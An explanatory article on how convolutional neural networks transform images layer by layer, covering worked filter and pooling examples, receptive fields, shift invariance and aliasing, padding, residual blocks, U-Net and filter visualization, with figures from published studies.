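# How convolutional networks transform images layer by layer, and what pictures of the layers can show

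## How a convolutional network turns an image into feature maps

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one stack of number grids into another. Most of the layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across their input and record one number at each position. A training procedure finds the weights from examples. In the best-known use, image classification, the last layer gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "keyboard" or "Afghan hound". Engineers also use the earlier layers as the first stage of systems that locate objects or trace their outlines.

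A computer stores a grayscale photograph as a rectangular grid with one number per pixel. In the usual 8-bit convention, described in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 0 is black and 255 is white. A color image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue, so a color image 224 pixels square holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Information about edges or objects such as dogs lies in how neighboring numbers differ, not in any single number, and a filter measures these differences.

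### One filter, worked by hand

Take a 6×6 grayscale image with a dark left half and a bright right half, writing 0 for dark and 1 for bright, and a 3×3 filter whose rows are all −1 0 1:

```
image            filter        feature map

0 0 0 1 1 1      -1 0 1        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1      -1 0 1        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1      -1 0 1        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1                    0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1
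0 0 0 1 1 1
```

The network places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the filter's nine weights by the pixel underneath, and adds up the products. All nine pixels there are 0, so the total is 0. One column further right, the filter's right-hand column lies over 1s and the other two columns over 0s. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows total 3. After another step, the pixels under each row are 0 1 1, and the total is still 3 because the middle weight is 0. At the last position, every pixel is 1, so the −1s and +1s cancel and the total is 0. A 3×3 filter fits into a 6×6 image at four positions across and four down, so the results form a 4×4 grid, called a feature map. Each number in it is an activation.

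This operation is called convolution, though strictly speaking, convolution flips the filter in both directions before sliding it, and the version without the flip is correlation. Birchfield notes that most image-processing libraries compute correlation anyway. The distinction hardly matters for a network, since training can arrive at the flipped weights as easily as the unflipped ones. The filter in the example is the Prewitt operator, a standard hand-designed edge detector that is much older than its use here. Its three identical rows make it less sensitive to noise. Birchfield scaled edge filters to respond equally to a real edge, then measured how strongly they responded to pure noise on a flat surface. The single row −1 0 1 gave a spread of 20.93, compared with 12.29 for the Prewitt operator.

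Two more steps finish the feature map. The layer adds a bias, one learned number per filter, to every entry. It then applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. With a bias of 0, these steps don't change the example. With a bias of −1, the rows become 0 2 2 0, and any edge that totals 1 or less disappears, so the bias works as a threshold. If the image is reversed, with a bright left half and a dark right half, the convolution gives 0 −3 −3 0. ReLU turns this into a row of zeros, so the network needs a second filter to detect both kinds of edge. ReLU also makes stacking layers worthwhile, because two convolutions with nothing nonlinear between them are equivalent to a single, larger convolution.

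Many layers then apply pooling. Max pooling divides the feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. With 2×2 blocks and a stride of 2 (the window moves two positions at a time), the 4×4 map above shrinks to a 2×2 grid of 3s. This discards some information about position. For example, an image with columns 0 0 1 0 1 1, which contains a thin bright stripe and a bright area, gives feature-map rows of 3 0 0 3, which pool to the same 2×2 grid.

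People give two reasons for discarding this information. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a teaching tool of the same name, says that smaller grids mean fewer parameters and less risk that the network memorizes its training images. The other reason is tolerance to small shifts, since a strong activation can move within its block without changing the maximum. That tolerance is only partial. Moving the edge in the example one column to the right changes the feature-map rows to 0 0 3 3 and the pooled rows to 0 3.

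Convolutions can also have a stride. A filter with a stride of 2 is applied at every other position, which roughly halves the grid's width and height without pooling. If the border isn't padded with extra pixels, an input *n* wide, a filter or pooling window *k* wide and a stride of *s* give an output (*n* − *k*)/*s* + 1 wide, rounded down.

The filter uses the same nine weights at every position. This keeps the number of weights small, and it means that when the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, a property called translation equivariance. Birchfield tested the benefit of this property on a toy problem, telling plus signs from circles in 16×16 images. The shapes lay near the center in the training images and near the corners in the test images. A small network without convolution scored 100% on the training images and 73.3% on the test images, while a small convolutional network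 scored 100% on both. However, the convolutional network also ended by taking the maximum of each feature map over the whole image, which discards position, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the shared filters.

### Why the second layer combines patterns

A working layer has dozens or hundreds of filters. Each produces its own feature map, and the maps stack up into the layer's output, one map to a channel. A filter in the next layer extends through the entire stack. What people call a 3×3 filter therefore has 3 × 3 × *C* weights, where *C* is the number of channels in its input: 27 for a color image, 864 if the layer below has 96 filters. All the products go into one sum, so the filter still gives a single number at each position:

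$$y(i,j)=\max\Bigl(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w(u,v,c)\,x(si+u,\;sj+v,\;c)\Bigr)$$

Here *x* is the input, *w* the filter's weights, *b* its bias and *s* the stride. The indices *u* and *v* give the position within the filter, and *c* gives the channel.

In the first layer, *c* runs over red, green and blue, so a filter can only compare one color with another, or light with dark. In the second layer, *c* runs over the first layer's feature maps, so the same formula combines patterns.

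The small example extends to show this. Keep the vertical-edge filter and add its transpose, with rows −1 −1 −1, 0 0 0 and 1 1 1, which responds where dark lies above bright. Let the 6×6 image be dark except for a 3×3 block of 1s in its bottom right quarter. The two first-layer maps, their sum, and the result of subtracting 3 and applying ReLU are:

```
vertical     horizontal     sum          bias -3, ReLU

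0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0      0 1 2 3        0 2 3 3      0 0 0 0
0 2 2 0      0 1 2 3        0 3 4 3      0 0 1 0
0 3 3 0      0 0 0 0        0 3 3 0      0 0 0 0
```

The last grid is the output of a 1×1 second-layer filter with a weight of 1 on each channel and a bias of −3. It is 0 everywhere except at the corner of the bright block. If the image had only a straight vertical or horizontal edge, the output would be 0 everywhere, because one of the two maps would be all zeros and the other would never exceed 3. A 1×1 filter that took only one of the maps as input could not distinguish the corner from a straight edge.

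### The sizes in a full network

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) describes an eight-layer classifier that closely follows AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classifier's first five layers are convolutional. All the pooling windows are 3×3 with a stride of 2, so they overlap slightly.

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Numbers |
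|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224×224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| Layer 1, 7×7 filters, stride 2 | 110×110 | 96 | 1,161,600 |
| Layer 1 after pooling | 55×55 | 96 | 290,400 |
| Layer 2, 5×5 filters, stride 2 | 26×26 | 256 | 173,056 |
| Layer 2 after pooling | 13×13 | 256 | 43,264 |
| Layer 3, 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 13×13 | 384 | 64,896 |
| Layer 4, 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 13×13 | 384 | 64,896 |
| Layer 5, 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 13×13 | 256 | 43,264 |
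| Layer 5 after pooling | 6×6 | 256 | 9,216 |

(A filter 7 wide moving in steps of 2 fits into 224 pixels only 109 times, so the published 110 implies a little padding at the border.)

The grid never grows. It shrinks from 50,176 positions to 36, staying at 13×13 through layers 3 and 4. The total number of values both rises and falls. The first convolution increases it almost eightfold, and even after pooling, the first layer's output has nearly twice as many values as the image, because the number of positions has fallen by a factor of about 17 while the number of channels has grown from 3 to 96. The total drops below the image's only after the second layer's pooling, then rises by half in layer 3 and ends at about 6% of the image's total.

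Birchfield's rule of thumb for such designs is to double the channels each time pooling halves the grid in both directions. Pooling leaves a quarter of the positions, so doubling the channels halves the total number of values. The rule is supposed to keep that total roughly constant.

After layer 5, the network rearranges the 9,216 numbers from a grid into a single list. Each of the 4,096 units in layer 6 takes a weighted sum of the whole list, with a separate weight for every entry. Layer 7 does the same with the 4,096 outputs of layer 6. Because layer 6 doesn't share weights, it needs 9,216 × 4,096, or about 37.7 million weights, while the 96 filters of layer 1 need only 14,112. The final layer computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results,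 so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

Training runs labeled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct label falls. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Backpropagation then calculates, from the last layer to the first, how the loss would change with each weight and bias. Training adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

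### Where the design came from

The alternation of filtering and pooling goes back to physiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anesthetized cats and classed 233 as "simple" and 70 as "complex". A simple cell fired for a slit or edge of light at one angle and in one place. Seventeen of the simple cells had the layout of the filter worked through above, with an excitatory region beside an inhibitory one. A complex cell was equally selective for angle but much less so for position. Hubel and Wiesel suggested, with a warning not to take the scheme literally, that each complex cell collects the outputs of simple cells with the same angle and staggered positions, which is close to what pooling does to a feature map. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, simulated a network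 based on this idea. Planes of cells with shared weights alternated with planes of cells that responded if any of a small group below them did, and the planes shrank from 10×10 or more in the first stage to a single cell in the last. The network learned to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 without labels. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the alternation but trained the weights on labeled digits, most of them from US zip codes. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because connections shared weights, and it got 3.4% of the test characters wrong. Each map in its second set of filters drew on only one or two of the four maps below, whereas Fukushima's cells drew on all 24, so using full-depth filters is a design choice. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with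 Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, scaled the approach up to 60 million parameters in a network now called AlexNet. Its 16.4% error in the ImageNet contest, against 26.1% for the runner-up, brought neural networks back into the mainstream of computer vision.

In 2026 convolutional networks are used alongside vision transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other and scale better to very large models. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) still describes convolutional networks as a "strong and widely adopted baseline" in industrial inspection. The *DINOv3* (2025) family of vision models includes convolutional versions that learned from a much larger transformer.

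### Coarser and more refined

People often say that a convolutional network's representation becomes coarser or more refined with depth. Either word can refer to the spatial resolution, the size of the region that one activation describes, or how specific that description is.

Resolution is the number of positions on the grid, and it falls from 224×224 to 6×6 in the table above. The region, or receptive field, is the patch of the input image that can affect one activation. In the edge example, this patch is 3×3 pixels for an entry of the feature map and 4×4 for an entry of the pooled grid. Specificity is how narrow a range of patterns will activate a unit strongly, and by that measure the corner filter is more specific than either of the edge filters that feed it. Birchfield writes that a network trades a little detail at many positions for "more detail at fewer positions". The added detail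 is in the number of channels, while the picture itself becomes less sharp.

Fukushima described specificity, region size and resolution as changing together. In his network, cells in higher stages respond to more complicated features, have larger receptive fields and are spaced more sparsely on their planes. But he chose the sparser spacing to match the growing receptive fields, and the three quantities can change separately. In layers 3 to 5 of Zeiler and Fergus's network, before the final pooling, resolution stays at 13×13 while the region keeps growing, since each 3×3 filter takes in the neighbors of the position below it. The corner filter raises only specificity, because its output has the same 4×4 grid as the edge maps and each entry depends on the same 3×3 pixels. Pooling lowers resolution and enlarges the region, but it makes the description less specific, because an edge anywhere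 in the block now produces a response. Hubel and Wiesel noted the same effect in the cat, where the complex cells were in one sense less selective than the simple cells that supposedly feed them. Le Cun and colleagues thought this loss was harmless and even useful, arguing that higher-level features need less precise locations and that a slight distortion of the digit then disturbs the representation less.

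The three also require different evidence. Resolution and region follow from filter sizes and strides, so anyone can compute them before training. An untrained network has the same grids and receptive fields at every layer as a trained one, but its feature maps are, in Birchfield's word, "nonsense". Specificity depends on the weights. The familiar claim that successive layers go from edges to whole objects is about specificity, so supporting it requires experiments on trained networks.

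## What the architecture decides: resolution, field of view and the return of detail

To compute a receptive field, let *r* be its width in input pixels, and *j* the distance, also in input pixels, between neighboring positions on a layer's grid. For the image itself both are 1. A layer whose filter or pooling window is *k* wide and moves in steps of *s* changes them as follows:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

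A filter *k* wide covers *k* neighboring positions in the layer below, spaced *j* input pixels apart. Its receptive field is as wide as that of one position plus (*k* − 1) × *j* pixels. A layer's stride doesn't affect its own receptive field, but a stride above 1 spaces its outputs further apart, so later filters cover more of the image.

The network in *CNN Explainer*, a teaching tool by Wang and colleagues, is small enough to work through in full. It passes a 64×64 image through two unpadded 3×3 convolutions and a 2×2 pooling layer, then through a second set of the same three layers.

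| Layer | *k* | *s* | Field *r* | Spacing *j* | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 62×62 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 60×60 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 30×30 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 28×28 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 26×26 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 13×13 |

Each entry in the last feature maps depends on a 16×16 patch, a sixteenth of the image's area. (The 13 patches across the image are spaced 4 pixels apart, so they span its full width of 16 + 12 × 4 = 64 pixels.) Only the output layer combines information from the whole image, by taking a weighted sum of every entry in those maps. A weighted sum can add evidence from opposite corners, but it can't make the evidence in one corner count only when something else appears in the other.

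For the eight-layer classifier of Zeiler and Fergus, the same arithmetic gives a field of 7 pixels after layer 1 and 27 after layer 2. The pooling that follows widens it to 43, and layers 3, 4 and 5 widen it to 75, 107 and 139. The last pooling widens it to 171 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the recursion in the other direction, from one output position back to the image, and solved it:

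$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

For the small network the sum is 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 15, which gives 16 again. Many newer networks have branches that split and rejoin, so several routes of different lengths lead from the image to the output. If the branches line up, the receptive field of the whole is the largest among the routes. Araujo and colleagues wrote a program to do the bookkeeping and ran it on well-known networks:

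| Network | Receptive field at the last feature map, in pixels |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 195 |
| VGG-16 | 212 |
| MobileNet | 315 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 |
| Inception-v3 | 1,311 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 3,039 |

All of these networks have a total stride of 32, so a 224-pixel image becomes a grid of about 7×7. The receptive field grows fifteenfold across them, and in the later networks it usually covers the whole image. ImageNet accuracy among them rises roughly with the logarithm of the field's width. Araujo and colleagues suspect that high accuracy requires a wide field, but they can't be sure because depth, number of filters and other design features changed along with it. No simple rule accounts for VGG-16, which is slightly more accurate than MobileNet despite having a smaller field, and needs 27 times as much computation.

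### How much of the field matters

A pixel inside the receptive field can affect the activation, but some pixels have far more ways of doing so than others. In the small network, count the routes by which each pixel in a row of the 16×16 patch can reach one entry in the last feature map:

```
1  3  8  14  23  31  39  43  43  39  31  23  14  8  3  1
```

The outermost pixel has a single route, through the outermost weight of every filter. A pixel in the middle has 43. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 1 route and each of the four central pixels has 43 × 43 = 1,849. The middle 8×8 pixels make up a quarter of the patch and hold 70% of the routes. (For any one image, max pooling uses only some of these routes, since it passes on one value per window.)

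Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out the general form of this pattern. They measured a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel, and defined the effective receptive field as the set of pixels whose influence is not negligible. The simplest case is a stack of *n* layers with filters *k* wide, a stride of 1, equal weights and no nonlinearity. There the derivative is proportional to the number of routes. Adding a layer convolves the row of counts with another row of *k* ones, which is also how the odds for a total change when one adds another die to the throw. By the central limit theorem the counts approach a bell curve, or Gaussian. Each layer adds (*k*² − 1)/12 to its variance, so its standard deviation is

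$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For *n* layers of *k*×*k* filters, the full receptive field is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With 24 layers of 3×3 filters, the full field is 49 pixels wide and the effective field has a standard deviation of 4 pixels. With 96 layers, these grow to 193 and 8 pixels. The effective field grows with the square root of depth, while the full field grows roughly in proportion to depth, so the effective field covers a smaller share of the full field in deeper networks.

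Real networks have unequal weights and nonlinearities. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the derivative averages to zero, but its variance follows the same recursion and so has the same bell shape. Luo and colleagues extended this to ReLU by assuming that the pattern of switched-off units is independent of the weights, which is only approximately true. Their simulations came close to the prediction. On logarithmic axes, the effective width grew with depth at a slope of 0.56 (predicted 0.5), and its share of the full field fell at a slope of −0.43 (predicted −0.5).

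Training changes the weights, so Luo and colleagues also measured two networks before and after it. One labeled every part of a street scene and had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across at the start of training to about 150 at the end, which is 30% of the theoretical width and less than a tenth of the area. The other classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 photographs. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, but even after training its effective field did not fill the image. Two networks from the same family are too few to make 30% a general figure, but in both the effective field was clearly smaller than the theoretical one. If a unit is illustrated with image crops the size of its theoretical field, much of each crop may therefore hardly affect its activation.

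The effective field also varies within one image. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) measured it in a network that smooths images. The field was small at every smoothing setting for a point on a strong edge, but for a point away from any edge it grew as the smoothing got stronger, and most of it stayed within the outline of the object. So the effective field depends on the weights and the image as well as the architecture. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the terms differently, with "effective receptive field" meaning the whole region of the image that can affect a unit and "receptive field" meaning the positions it connects to in the layer directly below.

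### What a shift of one pixel does

When the input to a convolution with a stride of 1 shifts, the output shifts with it, but subsampling breaks this. The 6×6 image with an edge down the middle gave feature-map rows of 0 3 3 0 and pooled rows of 3 3. If the edge moves one column to the left, so that the image's rows read 0 0 1 1 1 1, the feature-map rows become 3 3 0 0, which is the same response one step over. The pooled rows, however, become 3 0, and a later layer that averages over the map gets 1.5 instead of 3. The pooled rows were 0 3 for the image with the edge shifted right. Its edge is two pixels from the edge in the left-shifted image, which is a full step of the pooling window, so the pooled rows of these two images are the same response one position apart.

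Engineers call this aliasing. By the sampling theorem, keeping only every second value of a signal is safe only if nothing in the signal varies faster than one cycle every four values. Sharp responses such as 0 3 3 0 contain variation faster than that, and subsampling turns it into a false pattern that depends on where the samples fall. Each further stride of 2 doubles the smallest input shift that moves the output without changing its values. With a total stride of 32, only one shift in 32 does this along each axis, or one in 1,024 across both.

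Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, tested how well feature maps follow shifts of the image in a VGG network, a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions with five poolings. Up to the first pooling, the maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only when the image shifted by a multiple of two pixels, and that number doubled at each later pooling.

A one-pixel shift can also change the final label. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted 1,000 random images by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed in six ready-made ImageNet classifiers. Their highest figure, the often-quoted 30% or so, comes from tests in which they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a larger canvas. When they shifted an ordinary crop, of the kind the networks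 had trained on, the label changed for 5% to 14% of images in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, which is still a lot for a shift no person would notice. They also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and the rate rose with depth.

Training on randomly placed crops had taught these networks to ignore small shifts, but only in familiar pictures. When a photograph closely resembled others in the training set, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label. For unusual photographs, it changed the label nearly 30% of the time, even with ordinary crops. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to photographers' habits. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier in ImageNet, for instance, is a centered close-up of the dog's face, so a network can reach zero training error even if it tolerates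 shifts only in pictures of that type.

The textbook cure for aliasing is to blur before subsampling. Max pooling had seemed to leave no place for a blur, but Zhang pointed out that it amounts to two steps: take the maximum at every position, then keep every second result. Only the second step aliases, so the blur belongs between them. In a wider version of the edge image, the feature map has two 3s in a row of 0s, and taking the maximum of each neighboring pair gives three 3s. Blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ then gives:

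```
maximum at every position     0      3      3      3      0
after blurring                0.75   2.25   3      2.25   0.75

kept, edge in one place       0.75          3             0.75    sum 4.5
kept, edge one pixel over            2.25          2.25           sum 4.5
```

The values still differ, but their sum is now the same in both cases, and so is any average over the map. Without the blur, the sums are 3 and 6.

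Zhang retrained several networks with this change and measured how often two shifted copies of an image got the same label. On ImageNet, a blur with five weights raised this agreement from 89.2% to 91.3% for ResNet-50 and from 78.2% to 82.5% for AlexNet. Accuracy also rose in every architecture he tried (from 76.2% to 77.0% in ResNet-50), even though blurring discards information. The gains in agreement were largest on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network that had never trained on shifted copies, where a blur with seven weights raised it from 88.1% to 98.1%. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of the blur, agreement fell slightly, because the training loss doesn't directly measure it.

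Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own methods and found that, with small photographs on a larger canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They argue that blurring guarantees a constant sum only in a linear system, and that the next ReLU can undo it. In the example, if the next layer subtracts 2.5 and applies ReLU, the first row of kept values becomes 0 0.5 0 and the second becomes 0 0, so the sums differ again. The only remedy that worked completely in their tests was to leave out subsampling. A CIFAR-10 network without it was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at roughly 80%, but the amount of computation makes this impractical for large images.

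Other designs change the sampling itself. The layers in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) compare the possible sampling grids and keep the one with the strongest activations, so the grid moves with the image. In the edge example, such a layer would always keep the two 3s. This gives perfect invariance without a blur, at least in tests with circular shifts, where pixels pushed off one side come back on the other. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) removes the fast variation exactly before subsampling and proves that one such layer preserves shifts, but the proof may fail for several such layers in a row.

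### How the border gives away position

Circular shifts avoid a second problem, which arises at the border of the image. Most networks surround each feature map with zeros before convolving so that the grid doesn't shrink, and those zeros can make the output depend on position. For example, a 3×3 filter with a 1 in its top left corner and 0s elsewhere copies its input one step down and to the right. In an image that is black except for one pixel of value 1, that pixel stays on the grid if it starts in the top left corner but drops off if it starts in the bottom right. The maximum over the whole map, which should discard position, is then 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

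*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that training finds such filters. Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network with one layer and a single 5×5 filter to identify its position. The network classified every case correctly. They repeated the task with full-sized networks, adding increasingly wide black borders to move the patches away from the edge. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with a border of 128 pixels, although no point in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge. BagNet-33, which restricts each unit to a 33×33 region of the image, failed far from the border. Filters from ordinary ImageNet training carried position information further inward than random filters did, so the effect does not arise only from training on a task that requires position.

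Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether image classifiers encode position when their training doesn't require it. They froze each network and trained one additional 3×3 layer to turn its feature maps into the same left-to-right ramp for every photograph. Given only the photograph, the additional layer produced output with a rank correlation of 0.01 with the ramp. The correlation was 0.74 with feature maps from VGG-16 and 0.93 with those from ResNet-152. For a blank white image, the ResNet-152 correlation was 0.99, so the position information can't have come from the content of the photographs.

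When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16 and kept its weights, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding is therefore probably the main source of the position information, although removing it also gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. The correlation also rose with depth, from 0.10 for the first of VGG's five blocks to 0.66 for the last. Some of that rise may reflect the number of channels, which grows from 64 to 512. But the last two blocks have 512 channels each, and the correlation still rose from 0.61 to 0.66 between them. We would expect a rise with depth because receptive fields grow with each layer, so the zeros at the border can affect more positions.

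The position information that padding gives a network can be useful. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG networks from scratch to label every pixel of an image, the version with padding scored 23.1% for overlap with the correct regions, and the version without padding scored 12.3%. But Kayhan and van Gemert found that removing position information helped when training data were scarce.

The two lines of work can both be right about convolution without padding, though they seem to contradict each other. Kayhan and van Gemert rank it as the type of convolution that most allows a network to exploit position, while Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) report in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network cannot encode position without padding. Without padding, an activation is the same function of its patch wherever the patch lies, so it gives no information about location beyond what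 the patch shows. But fewer filter positions cover a pixel near the border than one in the middle, and an object at the very edge may produce no response.

### Blocks that amend what they receive

VGG and AlexNet replace the representation at every layer. A residual block instead computes *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* is a short series of convolutions, so it adds a correction to its input. Residual networks, or ResNets, chain these blocks in several stages. Within a stage, the grid and the number of channels stay the same so that the input and correction can be added. Between stages, the grid halves in width and height. In ResNet-50, a 224-pixel image goes through 16 blocks on grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7.

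In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from trained networks. On CIFAR-10, deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a ResNet with 110 layers in 54 blocks, deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that halve the grid, where the error rose modestly. Deleting 10 random blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance. The error also rose only gradually as they swapped more blocks that work on the same grid.

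Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the sums. Two blocks compute

$$x + F_1(x) + F_2\bigl(x + F_1(x)\bigr)$$

and at each block the data can go through *F* or around it, so there are four routes. A network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ routes, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. In a plain stack there is only one route, and any deletion cuts it. Most of the routes are also fairly short. In the 54-block network, more than 95% pass through between 19 and 35 blocks, and nearly all of the training signal flows through routes of 5 to 17 blocks. When Veit and colleagues trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, it had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training. They concluded that a ResNet behaves like a collection of shallower networks. This also fits a result from Luo and colleagues, that connections which skip layers make the effective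 receptive field smaller. A route that bypasses most blocks gathers pixels from a narrow region, and the large ResNet fields listed above are those of the longest route.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggest that a block can still work when the one before it is missing because all the blocks in a stage work on the same set of features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later ones improve it, with each feature staying in its own channel. Deleting a block then gives the next one a slightly worse version of its usual input. On this view, a new level of description begins with each stage rather than each layer.

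If this is right, the blocks' outputs should on average equal the feature's final value. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average difference was close to zero in the first three stages, while the fourth stage underestimated the final values. The spread of the differences also shrank from block to block, which they take as a sign that the estimates converge. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because the spread would tend to shrink even if the blocks' corrections were random. The natural stand-in for a feature's final value is the output of the stage's last block. An earlier block's output differs from it by the sum of the corrections still to come, and fewer corrections remain toward the end of a stage.

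Greff and colleagues also describe one filter in the first stage of a ResNet-50. Of the nine image patches that activated it most strongly in the first block, six showed shiny highlights and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. The filter seems to have become more selective while still responding to the same kind of feature. This is only one illustration, and the deletion and swapping experiments are stronger evidence. They show that many blocks in a stage accept and produce much the same kind of representation, and that the number of layers in a ResNet is a poor guide to how many levels of description it has.

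### Getting fine detail back

A classifier can afford to end on a 7×7 grid. A network that has to outline a tumor or a road needs an answer for every pixel, and enlarging the coarse map will not provide one. Writing each pooled value twice, for instance, turns feature-map rows of 0 3 3 0 and 3 0 0 3, which pool alike, into 3 3 3 3. The difference between them survives only in the map from before the pooling. (Invertible networks avoid the loss by moving fine detail into extra channels.)

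U-Net, which Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 for biomedical images, keeps its earlier maps to restore fine detail. Its first half shrinks the grid in the usual way, and its second half enlarges it step by step. After each enlargement, the network stacks the saved map of the same size onto the enlarged one as extra channels, so the next filter can combine the saved map's fine position with the enlarged map's wider context. Feature pyramid networks, a design for detecting objects, add the two maps instead of stacking them, and make predictions at several resolutions to detect both small and large objects.

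Aliasing affects these networks as well. Zhang tested a U-Net that draws building fronts from a plan of where the windows and doors go. As he shifted the plan sideways, the number of bars in one window changed from two to one and back. Blurring at each downsampling and upsampling step made the output more stable, and with a three-weight blur the window kept the same pattern at every shift. Stronger blurs made the output even more stable, but visibly smoother than real buildings.

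Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues reversed the usual order in *Top-Down Networks* (2020). Their network starts from a small, blurred copy of the image and gradually enlarges its feature maps while merging in sharper copies. By their calculation, its first layer already has a receptive field about as large as that of the last layer in the conventional network they compare it with. (They call this the effective receptive field, though they compute it with the recursion for *r* and *j*.) On three collections of small images, the reversed networks were about as accurate as the conventional ones, although the reversed ResNet-32 was somewhat less accurate than the original. The reversed networks were more robust to random noise in the input but needed more parameters, in one case 3.4 million instead of 1 million. Shrinking the grid with depth is evidently not essential for classifying images 28 to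 32 pixels wide. Lelekas and colleagues did not test the reversed order on images as large as ImageNet photographs, where starting with fine detail takes the most computation and the conventional order can save the most by shrinking the grid.

The receptive field limits what a unit can respond to. In Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, nothing outside a 7×7 pixel patch can affect a layer 1 activation, and a layer 2 unit could detect a whole face only if the face were at most 27 pixels wide. A layer 5 unit's receptive field is 139 pixels wide, which leaves room for a dog's head, but the unit could still respond only to a patch of brown fur in the middle. The filter weights determine what a unit responds to within its receptive field. For example, transposing the vertical-edge filter leaves the grid, stride and receptive field unchanged but makes the unit respond to horizontal edges.

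## Visual explainers: looking directly at filters and feature maps

The simplest way to see what training has put into a filter is to draw its weights, which works well in the first layer. A 7×7 filter in Zeiler and Fergus's classifier has three weights at each of its 49 positions, for red, green and blue, so a program can use them as the color values of a pixel. Weights can be negative, unlike screen color values, so the program shifts and scales them to make zero mid-gray. A vertical-edge filter with rows of −1 0 1, the same for all three colors, appears as a black, a gray and a white stripe.

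The drawing is easy to interpret because a first-layer filter multiplies and adds pixels directly. Among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the one with the same pattern as the filter gives the largest total, so the drawing also shows the patch that the filter responds to most strongly. AlexNet's 11×11 filters are large enough to show stripes and blobs of color, while a 3×3 filter is only nine colored squares.

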